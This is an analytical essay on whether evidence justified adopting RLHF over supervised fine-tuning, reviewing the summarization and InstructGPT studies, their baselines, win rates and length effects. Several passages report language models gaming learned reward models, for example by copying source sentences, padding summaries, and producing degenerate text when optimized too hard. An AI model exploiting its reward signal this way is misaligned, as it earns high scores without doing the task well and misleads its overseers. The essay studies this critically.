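# Did evidence drive the move from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning from human preferences?

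## What are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human preferences?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two methods for turning a general text predictor into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. In SFT, a language model learns to reproduce example answers, most of which people wrote for this training. In RLHF, people judge which of the model's answers are better, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Between 2020 and 2023, language model developers went from using SFT alone to using RLHF as well.

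Writers on AI often cite the move from SFT to RLHF as a case where a new method won because experiments showed it was better. They usually mean the experiments on InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. This account tends to combine three claims: that human judgements of answers are useful training data, that reinforcement learning is the right way to use them, and that another method replaced SFT. The third claim needs qualifying, because standard RLHF begins with a round of SFT. The first two are separate empirical questions, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

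### From text predictor to assistant

Both methods start from a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of text, and so continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, John McCain and the weekday on which 2009 began. This was a reasonable prediction, because many web pages look like that. Given the same words, Tülu 3 405B, an assistant developed using SFT, training on comparisons and other methods, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

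In *RLHF Deciphered*, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call the underlying problem an objective mismatch. Training fits the model to the statistics of text, but a user wants help with a particular goal, and for many goals nobody can write down a formula to optimize. Their example is a request for something funny. SFT trains the model on examples of good answers instead, while RLHF is an attempt to estimate the formula from people's choices.

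### How SFT works

SFT keeps the training procedure of the base model and changes the text. Developers collect prompts and pay people, known in this field as labelers, to write a demonstration, meaning an example answer, for each one. They then adjust the model so that the demonstrations become more probable. The quantity that training minimizes (the loss) is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstration *y*, made up of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, given the prompt *x*:

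SFT loss = −[ log π(*y*₁ | *x*) + log π(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log π(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁) ]

Here π is the model, and each term is the log of the probability it gives to the next token of the demonstration, given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6, so training corrects the model most strongly where it gives the labeler's tokens low probability. The loss does not depend on whether the labeler's answer is good.

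### How RLHF works

Ouyang and colleagues described a method with three steps. Developers first apply SFT to a base model. They then have labelers compare answers to the same prompt, and use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, they use a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) to train the SFT model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. They can repeat the last two steps with new comparisons of the improved model's answers.

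The reward model is itself a language model. Developers remove the final layer, which assigns probabilities to tokens, and put in its place a layer that outputs one score, *r*. To learn from comparisons they need a link between scores and choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

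P(A preferred to B) = σ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) ), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the scores are equal, the predicted preference is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points likewise gives the chance that one beats the other. The loss for each comparison is then

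reward-model loss = −log σ( *r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected) )

Suppose the reward model scores answer A one point above answer B. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler also chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. In the second case, training moves the two scores towards each other or reverses their order. Adding ten points to every score would not change the loss, because the formula uses only the gap between scores. Comparisons can therefore reveal only relative quality, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Such data do not show whether both answers were good or both were bad.

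In the reinforcement learning step the model writes its own answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and training maximizes the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β · log[ π(*y* | *x*) / π_SFT(*y* | *x*) ]

The score *r* moves the model towards answers that people would probably prefer. The rest of the expression is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It compares the answer's probability under the model in training, π, with its probability under the SFT model, and deducts more the further the first exceeds the second. The number β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.1, an answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model loses 0.23 points. Ouyang and colleagues also tried an extra term that rewards the model for continuing to predict ordinary text well, so that it would lose less of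 its skill on other tasks.

The penalty matters because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores mean little outside that range. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, rewarded a model for positive sentiment without the penalty, its output turned into strings of repeated words. They also give an exact formula for the ideal model with the penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability under the starting model by e^(*r*/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

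RLHF on this account reweights answers that the starting model could already produce. It can do so very forcefully. With β at 1, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.7, and with β at 0.1 by about 22,000. The same multiplication applies where the reward model has overrated an answer by a point. (Direct preference optimization, or DPO, a later method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, rests on a reformulation of this objective.)

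Nobody can compute the ideal model directly because there are too many possible answers, so PPO is a practical way to approach it. The model writes a batch of answers and the reward model scores them. PPO then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected, lowers it for the rest, and limits how much each update can change the model. The KL penalty separately discourages the model from moving too far from its starting point over the whole of training.

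### The intuitive case for each method

SFT is the simpler method, and Lambert describes RLHF as needing far more computing, data and time. Imitating labelers' answers should work well if the answers are excellent, but SFT also copies their flaws. A labeler's padding or factual error counts as much in the loss as the insight next to it. Training also differs from use, because during SFT every prediction follows text from the demonstration, whereas in use it follows text that the model itself has written. If the model makes an error in the third sentence of an answer, the fourth has to continue from that error, and the demonstrations contain little guidance on how to recover. Ziegler and colleagues argue on these grounds that supervised training alone cannot correct mistakes that arise when a model generates its own text.

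RLHF trains on the model's own answers, so its typical errors appear in training and can receive low scores. The score covers the whole answer and can push the model away from bad answers as well as towards good ones. For many tasks, comparing answers is also easier than writing demonstrations. Liu and colleagues mention tone, politeness and creativity, which have no single correct answer for a labeler to write down.

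Reinforcement learning from human preferences depends on the reward model, which estimates those preferences from the choices of particular people following particular instructions. People often disagree about which text is best. When Ziegler and colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, two of them agreed only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. A model trained hard to raise its reward score may produce answers that score well without being good, which researchers call over-optimization.

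### Early experiments

In one of the first studies, Christiano and colleagues trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People watched pairs of clips one to two seconds long and chose the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards. On the robot tasks, training with about 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons, were more mixed. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which they had no obvious way to write a reward formula, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. However, when they collected comparisons only at the start of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies. A year later, in *Reward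 learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), agents first imitated human experts and then improved using a learned reward, much the same order as in the later recipe for language models.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text by training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with PPO and a KL penalty. It worked well for simple matters of style. After 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred the trained model's cheerful continuations of a story to the untrained model's in 88% of cases, and its vivid descriptions in 86%. These percentages are win rates, the share of comparisons in which judges prefer one model's answer to another's. A win rate of 50% means no overall preference.

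Summarization was a harder task. After 60,000 comparisons, the RLHF model had a win rate of 97% against an SFT model on Reddit posts and 80% on news articles. But Ziegler and colleagues found that a trivial rule, copying the first three sentences of the text, had win rates of 97% and 89% against the same SFT model. On Reddit posts, labelers even preferred the copied sentences to the human-written summaries that the SFT model had learned to imitate, by 97% to 3%. The RLHF model also mostly copied, taking 71% of the sentences in its Reddit summaries and 98% of those in its news summaries straight from the source.

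Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the labelers' preference for copied text. One is that copying is an easy way to be accurate. In a small check of 30 Reddit posts, the RLHF model's summaries were accurate for 26 posts and the SFT model's for 8. The other is that hurried labelers can easily verify copied text, and they were instructed to penalize inaccuracy but given no instructions about copying. Under either explanation, the 97% win rate reflects the labelers' habits and their low opinion of the demonstrations as well as the training method, and it doesn't show how much each contributed.

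### Five tests of an evidence-driven change

A high win rate is therefore a starting point. To say that evidence drove a change of method, one would want the following:

1. A direct comparison with a strong baseline. The old method should run on the same base model and the same prompts, and should get as much care in tuning as the new one.
2. Matched budgets. An RLHF model has received everything that its SFT starting point received, plus the comparisons and more computing. A fair rival would get extra demonstrations for the same labeling money, and extra training as well.
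3. Independent replication, with other models and other labelers. Ziegler and colleagues themselves call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same workforce that supplied its training comparisons, since a good result may only show that the model has fitted those workers' judgements.
4. Adoption that follows the results. If developers switched before the comparisons existed, or because a competitor's product was selling, the evidence may be perfectly sound and still not be the cause.
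5. An advantage that lasts as base models improve and as people learn to write or select better demonstrations.

We can judge whether reinforcement learning from human preferences is better than supervised fine-tuning by looking for strong baselines, matched budgets and replication. The timing of adoption helps show whether people chose it for that reason. The two questions can have different answers, because a field may adopt a good method for poor reasons, or accept a series of weak comparisons as progress.

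Researchers more or less accepted weak comparisons in metric learning, a branch of machine learning that trains networks to place similar images close together and dissimilar ones far apart. For years, new papers reported large gains, often more than doubling the score of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, re-examined the comparisons and found that many were unfair. Some papers used a stronger network for the new method than its rivals had used. Most tuned their methods on the test data, which is meant to give an unbiased score.

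Musgrave and colleagues then reran 14 variants with the same network, image processing and amount of searching for good settings, and most of the progress disappeared. On a standard set of bird photographs, the contrastive loss matched an image to another of the same species 68.1% of the time, compared with 67.3% for SoftTriple, a method from 2019. On photographs of cars, the newer methods still did better, but by less than four percentage points at best. The literature had plenty of direct comparisons, but their baselines were weak. Most researchers had cited the low figures from earlier papers instead of running the old methods properly themselves.

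## Where did a small preference-trained model first beat a larger supervised one?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) used human preferences to train a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to summarize Reddit posts. Its summaries did better with labelers than those of a model ten times its size trained on demonstrations. Writers often credit InstructGPT with showing that a small preference-trained model can beat a much larger supervised one, but the summarization paper came out in September 2020, a year and a half before the InstructGPT paper. In the later paper, Ouyang and colleagues cite the summarization work and describe their own prompts as covering a much broader range of tasks.

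Several of the researchers had worked on the 2019 summarization experiments, in which labelers rewarded the model for copying. The new study was partly meant to test whether the method would work with better comparisons and larger models.

### The design

The posts came from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection of about three million Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, some sensitive topics and forums that a general reader would struggle to follow, and kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. This left 123,169 posts, about two-thirds of them on relationships. The researchers used the Reddit users' own summaries, which they call reference summaries, both as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and as the standard against which labelers judged every model.

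The supervised baselines were GPT-3-style models with 1.3, 3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. The researchers tried at least seven learning rates (the size of each training adjustment) and used the sampling setting that gave the best summaries. As a check, they ran the same procedure on news articles, where the 6.7B model slightly outscored leading systems from mid-2019 on ROUGE, a standard automatic measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference. However, they trained the Reddit baselines at a lower numerical precision than the reinforcement learning models, which they call an oversight. They estimate that this reduced the baselines' performance by less than a 20% increase in model size would have improved it.

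For the feedback models, labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the researchers released 64,832 of these comparisons. Labelers first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, because ambiguities are easier to notice that way. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. The researchers trained reward models on these judgments, then used PPO with a KL penalty to further train supervised models of 1.3B and 6.7B parameters to produce summaries that the reward models scored highly.

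Reinforcement learning needs posts but no reference summaries, so this stage could use 287,790 posts, including those whose summaries had failed the length filter. The feedback models therefore had access to more than twice as many posts as the supervised models, as well as the comparisons.

### Why the researchers changed how they collected comparisons

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues collected summary comparisons continuously while the model trained, and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. This gave better summaries than collecting all the comparisons at the start, but it was hard to manage. A bug in any part of the system stopped the whole process. By the time the researchers identified a careless labeler, the reward model might already have learned from that person's choices. They said this setup was why they hadn't noticed that labelers were rewarding copied sentences,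 and they planned to collect future data in separate batches.

Stiennon and colleagues sent labelers large batches and retrained the models between batches. They also supervised the labelers much more closely. According to OpenAI's own account, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the company hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to hurry. New labelers practised on examples the researchers had already judged, and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room, and some discussed disagreements with the researchers on video calls.

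Labelers and researchers agreed much more often than in 2019. When comparing summaries from the small supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Two labelers agreed 72% of the time on the comparisons used for training. In 2019, labelers and researchers agreed 38% or 46% of the time (the 2019 paper's text and table differ), but labelers then chose among four summaries, so guessing would have given 25% rather than 50%.

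A rough way to compare the two studies is to put agreement on a scale from 0% (chance) to 100% (perfect). On this scale, agreement between researchers and labelers rose from between 17% and 28% in 2019 to 54% in 2020, while agreement between pairs of researchers hardly changed, going from 48% to 46%. The task had remained about as subjective, and the labelers had learned to apply the researchers' standards. This makes the comparisons more consistent, but it also ties the results to OpenAI's definition of a good summary, which stresses how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who cannot read the post.

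### The small model's advantage

Labelers preferred the 1.3B feedback model's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for the supervised model ten times as large. These rates don't directly measure how often the smaller model would beat the larger one, but the Bradley–Terry formula gives an estimate of about 67%. The 6.7B feedback model beat the references 70% of the time.

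The researchers also asked labelers to rate single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage of the important points, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models scored higher than the supervised ones on all four, with the largest gain in coverage. Labelers gave a perfect overall score to 45% of the summaries from the 6.7B feedback model, compared with 20% of those from the supervised model of the same size and 23% of the reference summaries.

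These gains did not come from copying, as many of those in 2019 had. Stiennon and colleagues measured how much of each summary's word pairs also appeared, in the same order, in the post. The overlap was 46% for the 6.7B feedback model and 49% for its supervised counterpart. (At 1.3B the feedback model copied slightly more than the supervised one, 53% against 49%.)

On ROUGE, the usual automatic measure, the feedback models scored slightly lower than the supervised models. The case for them therefore depends on trusting people over ROUGE, and there is a good argument for doing so. In pairs of summaries from a supervised model, the one that labelers preferred had the higher ROUGE score only about 57% of the time, and for pairs from a feedback model, ROUGE predicted their preference no better than chance.

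But the comparisons were made by OpenAI's own labelers, whose judgements had also trained the reward models. Ziegler and colleagues had warned against this. As their main safeguard, the researchers judged some of the final comparisons themselves, and they agreed with the labelers 73% of the time. This agreement makes it unlikely that the models were exploiting a habit peculiar to the labelers, as the 2019 models had. It is weaker evidence about what other readers would prefer.

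### How much of the gap was length?

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the feedback models learned to write close to the 48-token limit. To estimate how much this mattered, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It predicts which summary wins from the models that wrote the two summaries and from the ratio of their lengths. In outline:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( *q*(A) − *q*(B) + *c* · log[ length(A) / length(B) ] )

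Here *q* is the quality of each model and *c* is the effect of length. If two summaries are equally long, the length ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so setting the last term to zero gives the expected win rate at equal length.

After controlling for length, the 6.7B feedback model's win rate against the references fell from 70% to 65%. The researchers report a drop of about five points across their feedback models, which would leave the small one at around 56%. They also estimate that length explains about a third of the gap between the feedback and supervised models at 6.7B. The 6.7B feedback model beat its supervised counterpart in every length group.

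Removing the whole effect of length may not be right, since a longer summary can contain more of what a reader needs. If the reader wants good coverage, controlling for length subtracts part of a real improvement. But it corrects too little for a reader who wants a short summary, because it treats extra length as neutral rather than as a drawback.

Some evidence suggests that the reward model gave summaries higher scores just for being longer. Labelers edited summaries to improve them, and other labelers compared the edited versions with the originals. When the edit made a summary longer, people preferred the edited version 89% of the time, and the 6.7B reward model scored it higher equally often. When the edit made the summary shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% to 66% of the time (the paper has two slightly different figures).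 Reinforcement learning against such a reward model would make summaries longer than labelers wanted, a problem that recurred with later assistants.

### News articles

The researchers then gave the Reddit-trained models news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without any further training. These articles are more than twice as long as the Reddit posts and very different in style. Labelers rated the summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality:

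| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 |
| Base model with examples in its prompt, 6.7B | 142 | 4.60 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 1.3B | 166 | 4.86 |
| Human feedback on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 |
| Supervised on news, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 |
| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

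On news articles, the small feedback model again beat a larger supervised one, which had about five times as many parameters. Supervised training on Reddit summaries does not seem to have helped with news, since the base model scored slightly higher without it. The 6.7B feedback model came close to a model trained on news summaries, although its summaries were little more than half as long.

Length matters here too, because the 6.7B feedback model's summaries were 48 characters longer than its supervised counterpart's and scored 0.84 points higher. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much each model's ratings rose with every 100 extra characters. Length would account for about a fifth of the difference by their estimate for the supervised model, and about half by their estimate for the feedback model. By either estimate, a good part of the advantage carried over to a new kind of text.

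The last row gives reason for caution about the references, because labelers preferred the article's first three sentences to everything else, as they had in 2019. The researchers suspected a mistake and looked at 143 comparisons between these sentences and the references. In 20 of them, labelers had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, and ten contained information that was not in the article, probably because the references were highlights from the news sites, written for people who had already seen the headline. A model could therefore do nearly as well as these references, or even better at equal length as OpenAI claims for its model, without summarizing news as well as a capable person.

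### Was reinforcement learning necessary?

The feedback models used comparisons and reinforcement learning, while the supervised models used neither. Stiennon and colleagues also tried a method called best-of-*n*, which separates the two. The supervised model writes *n* summaries of a post, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the answer. This method uses the comparisons without further training the model that writes the summaries.

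Labelers judged the best-of-*n* and PPO summaries to be of similar quality when their average reward was the same. The researchers mention this only briefly and publish no figures for it, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that most of the improvement came from the reward model and the comparisons used to train it. PPO's practical advantage is that the trained model needs to write only one summary per post, while best-of-*n* has to write and score many.

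The researchers also tested for over-optimization by weakening the KL penalty in steps, using an earlier reward model, and asking labelers to judge the resulting summaries. Quality rose at first, then fell while the predicted reward kept rising. In OpenAI's example, a 28-year-old had posted about wanting to take up gymnastics, and an over-trained model summarized the post in misspelt, abusive fragments. To get good results, the researchers therefore had to stop optimizing at a suitable point, and they needed human judgements to find it.

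### The missing baseline

Training the 6.7B model with reinforcement learning took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. Labelers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have trained a supervised model on good demonstrations that took labelers a similar amount of time to write. They did not run it because it was "prohibitively expensive".

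The most important gap in the study is that the feedback models learned from trained, closely supervised labelers, while the supervised models learned from summaries Reddit users had written of their own posts. Labelers gave a perfect score to only 23% of those summaries and to 20% of the 6.7B supervised model's, so the model had apparently learned to imitate mediocre summaries well. A larger model would mainly get better at the same imitation, which would not necessarily improve its summaries. The small model may therefore have beaten one ten times its size partly because the large model's training data limited how good its summaries could be.

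In the experiment, adding careful comparisons to scraped demonstrations produced much better summaries than using the demonstrations alone. This result is useful to anyone who has such a dataset and is deciding whether to pay for comparisons or for a larger model. It does not show that comparisons are a better use of labelers' time than demonstrations, or that RLHF would beat SFT on good examples.

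The machine learning conference NeurIPS published four reviews of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020). None of the reviewers asked for a supervised model trained on demonstrations of equal cost. One wanted comparisons with other summarization systems, particularly PEGASUS, and another wanted a comparison with the 2019 method. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its strong results and useful dataset, while noting that it had little technical novelty.

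A year later, some of the same researchers ran a version of the missing test on passages from books. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), they say it was still unclear whether comparisons beat an equal number of good demonstrations, and note that the Reddit summaries were often poor. This time the same trained labelers produced both kinds of data, and the researchers plotted the quality of a 6B model's summaries against the human time spent. Up to about 5,000 to 10,000 demonstrations, the two methods were about equally effective. After 10,000 to 20,000, additional comparisons helped far more than additional demonstrations. Labelers also made comparisons three times as fast as they wrote demonstrations.

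If comparisons had also been three times as fast as demonstrations for Reddit posts, labelers could have written about 21,600 demonstrations in the time they spent on 64,832 comparisons. That is slightly beyond the range in which comparisons overtook demonstrations on books. Based on the two studies together, I think good demonstrations would have narrowed the gap on Reddit without closing it, but summarizing book passages is a different task, and the relative speeds could easily have been different too.

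## What did InstructGPT compare, and what did it find?

In the InstructGPT study, Ouyang and colleagues applied the method that had worked for Reddit summaries to the many kinds of request that customers sent to OpenAI's models. They also paid labelers to write the demonstrations, so the supervised models no longer had to learn from whatever Reddit users had posted. This makes the study a better test of RLHF against SFT than the summarization work. Its best-known result, however, is a comparison with a base model. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3B InstructGPT model to those of the 175B GPT-3, which had not been trained on demonstrations.

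### Prompts and labelers

Customers rarely gave the original GPT-3 plain instructions, so the researchers first asked labelers to invent tasks and answer them. They trained an early InstructGPT on these answers using only SFT and released it to customers as a trial version in early 2021. Customers' prompts to this version became the main source of data. The researchers kept at most about 200 prompts per customer and took the 3,196 test prompts from customers with no prompts in the training data.

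Customers asked for a piece of writing in about 46% of their prompts, asked a general question in 12% and asked for ideas in 11%. They asked for a summary in only 4%. The researchers give the example of a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write demonstrations, rank answers and judge the finished models. Candidates had to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time on the first two tasks and whose replies earned about 6 out of 7 on the third. Once hired, labelers agreed with each other on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. OpenAI's researchers had agreed with each other about as often when comparing Reddit summaries.

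The labelers' work went into three sets of training data:

| Stage | Prompts | Invented by labelers | From customers | What labelers did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote one answer per prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked 4 to 9 answers per prompt |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Ranking let labelers produce comparisons quickly, since ordering four answers gives six pairs and ordering nine gives 36. The reward-model prompts therefore gave between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before the researchers discarded ties. These pairs overlap heavily because each answer appears in several of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted (it began to memorize its data) in a single pass through the data. They solved this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training example and averaging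 the loss over them.

Lambert notes that the paper does not specify whether the PPO prompts also appeared in the earlier stages.

### How the researchers trained the models

Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 models of three sizes, with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. They trained the SFT models for 16 passes through the demonstrations. After the first pass, the models got worse at predicting demonstrations outside the training set, which is usually a reason to stop. But reward-model scores and human ratings of their answers kept improving, so the researchers continued. They picked the final SFT models by reward-model score, so the SFT baseline also benefited a little from the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

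All three sizes of InstructGPT were trained with the same 6B-parameter reward model. A 175B reward model was less stable in training and would have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO. The 1.3B InstructGPT was therefore trained with a reward model nearly five times its size, though only the small model is needed to use it after training. During PPO, each model generated 256,000 answers, or about eight per prompt.

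The first PPO models did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests of language ability. To limit the damage, the researchers developed a variant called PPO-ptx, which mixes the original training text back in. It maximizes

(usual RLHF objective) + γ · average of log π(*z*)

The added average is taken over passages *z* from GPT-3's original training text, and it rises when the model predicts them well. This is the base model's training objective, so the model keeps training on its old task while it learns the new one. The researchers used eight such passages for every answer and set γ, the weight on this average, to 27.8.

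The researchers set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.02. Human ratings were poor both without any penalty and with β at 2. They also tested whether a stronger penalty would protect the model's old abilities, using the 1.3B model with base GPT-3 as the reference. Even at 100 times the normal strength, the penalty did not restore the lost scores, and it sharply reduced the reward.

In the paper, "InstructGPT" normally means the PPO-ptx models. Labelers liked them about as much as the models trained with ordinary PPO.

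### The headline comparison

Labelers evaluated the models by scoring several answers to the same prompt from 1 to 7 and ranking them. The researchers then calculated how often labelers preferred each model's answer to the 175B SFT model's. They chose that model as the baseline because its performance was near the middle of the range.

The 1.3B InstructGPT did better on this measure than the 175B GPT-3. The paper gives no percentage for how often labelers preferred the small model in side-by-side comparisons. The 1.3B model still did better when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt, which is text placed before the customer's prompt to show the model how to follow instructions. Two of the researchers competed to write this text, spending an hour each, and the reward model's scores decided the winner.

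Base GPT-3 was a weak baseline for this purpose because it often did not attempt the task. One example prompt in the paper asks in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. The 175B GPT-3 replied with three more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote a story about the frog. The researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but base models make this kind of mistake often enough that a much smaller model can win by doing what the prompt asks.

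SFT also teaches a model to follow instructions. In the researchers' rankings, the PPO models came first, followed by SFT, GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, and GPT-3 without one. The gap between the 1.3B InstructGPT and the 175B GPT-3 therefore includes the benefit of learning to follow instructions from demonstrations, as well as whatever RLHF added.

The small model that labelers preferred was not better on every measure. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, most of the PPO models gave truthful and informative answers somewhat more often than GPT-3, but the 1.3B PPO-ptx model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

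### Results for the largest models

The paper gives more exact results for the 175B models. Two of the opponents were versions of GPT-3 that the researchers had fine-tuned on FLAN and T0, collections of academic language tasks with an instruction attached to each. All the opponents in this table have 175 billion parameters, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals:

| InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT's win rate |
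|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79 ± 4% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on labelers' demonstrations (SFT) | 73.4 ± 2% |

Only the last row bears on the move from SFT to RLHF. It comes from a passing remark in the paper's introduction that InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against "our baseline", which the paper elsewhere defines as the 175B SFT model. The remark doesn't specify the size of the InstructGPT model, but it is probably 175B, since the same sentence discusses the 175B FLAN and T0 models. The paper's NeurIPS version omits the 73.4% figure from its main text.

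A win rate of about 73% is a large advantage over a model with the same architecture and number of parameters, but it is much smaller than the 85% that people tend to quote. Anyone who uses the 85% figure to argue for RLHF over SFT is counting the benefit of SFT as well as that of RLHF.

Training on FLAN or T0 is also supervised fine-tuning, so comparing the resulting models with the SFT model shows how much the choice of examples matters. The researchers used about a million examples from each collection, but fewer than 13,000 demonstrations from their own labelers for the SFT model. Even so, the FLAN model won only 29.8% of the time against the SFT model, and the T0 model 26.8%. Labelers therefore preferred the SFT model to the T0 model about 73% of the time, as often as they preferred InstructGPT to the SFT model. On this measure, choosing better examples for SFT helped as much as adding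 RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues attribute the academic collections' poor results to the kinds of task they contain. Researchers favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and questions with definite answers. These made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

The researchers rank the SFT model above GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, but in the table, InstructGPT's win rate is slightly higher against the SFT model than against few-shot GPT-3, which would make the SFT model the weaker of the two. The margins of error overlap, and labelers may have judged the pairs in separate rounds.

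Similarly, win rates against a shared baseline can put two models in the right order but exaggerate the distance between them. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the baseline and the FLAN model won 29.8%, so the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN model 87% of the time. It actually won 78% of the time. Against T0, the prediction is 88% and the result was 79%. This problem also applies to the headline result, because the chart behind it compares both models with the 175B SFT model.

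### Did the small model beat a large supervised one?

Accounts of the study often omit which 175B model lost. For example, the blog post *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF* praises "equal performance with ~100x fewer parameters" and gives the sizes as 175B and 1.3B, but doesn't mention whether the larger model was fine-tuned. Readers could easily conclude that a small model trained on human preferences beat a supervised model more than a hundred times its size.

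Ouyang and colleagues never state in words whether labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B SFT model. The evidence is a chart of each model's win rate against the 175B SFT model, and the paper does not give the values of the points. If the 1.3B InstructGPT's point is above 50%, labelers preferred it.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) used this chart to estimate how much larger a model would have to be to match the benefit of each training method. It estimated that adding RLHF to SFT helped more than making the model 130 times larger. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, is about 135 times the size of the smallest, with 1.3 billion, so this implies that the smallest InstructGPT did at least as well as the largest SFT model, with a win rate of 50% or more. The estimate cannot show how far above 50% the win rate is, because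 it already covers the whole range of sizes in the study.

Labelers preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B base model, whether or not the base model had a few-shot prompt. The small model also seems to have at least matched the 175B SFT model. That second result is more relevant to the choice between SFT and RLHF, but it rests on a reading of a plot. The summarization study is the clearer case of a small preference-trained model beating a larger supervised one, although its larger model was only ten times the size of the smaller one.

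### Did the SFT models get a fair chance?

The SFT baseline was well tuned, unlike the baselines in many of the metric-learning papers. The researchers tried seven learning rates for the two smaller SFT models and five for the largest, and varied the number of passes through the data. They could try only two learning rates for PPO at 175B. They chose among the PPO models by human ratings and among the SFT models by predicted ratings, which may have given the PPO models a slight advantage.

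The training data are a more serious problem. Labelers invented 89% of the SFT prompts, and the researchers produced many of these by combining the same instruction with different sets of examples. Customers wrote 80% of the reward-model prompts and all of the PPO and test prompts. InstructGPT was therefore trained on far more prompts like those in the test than the SFT model was. The SFT prompts were also much longer, averaging 408 tokens compared with 115 for the test prompts.

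Most demonstrations were also short. Half of the answers to labelers' own prompts had 18 tokens or fewer (about one sentence), and half of the answers to customers' prompts had 39 or fewer. That may be enough to classify a tweet or name a capital city, but nearly half of the customers' prompts asked for a piece of writing. A model trained on such short answers will probably write too little for those prompts.

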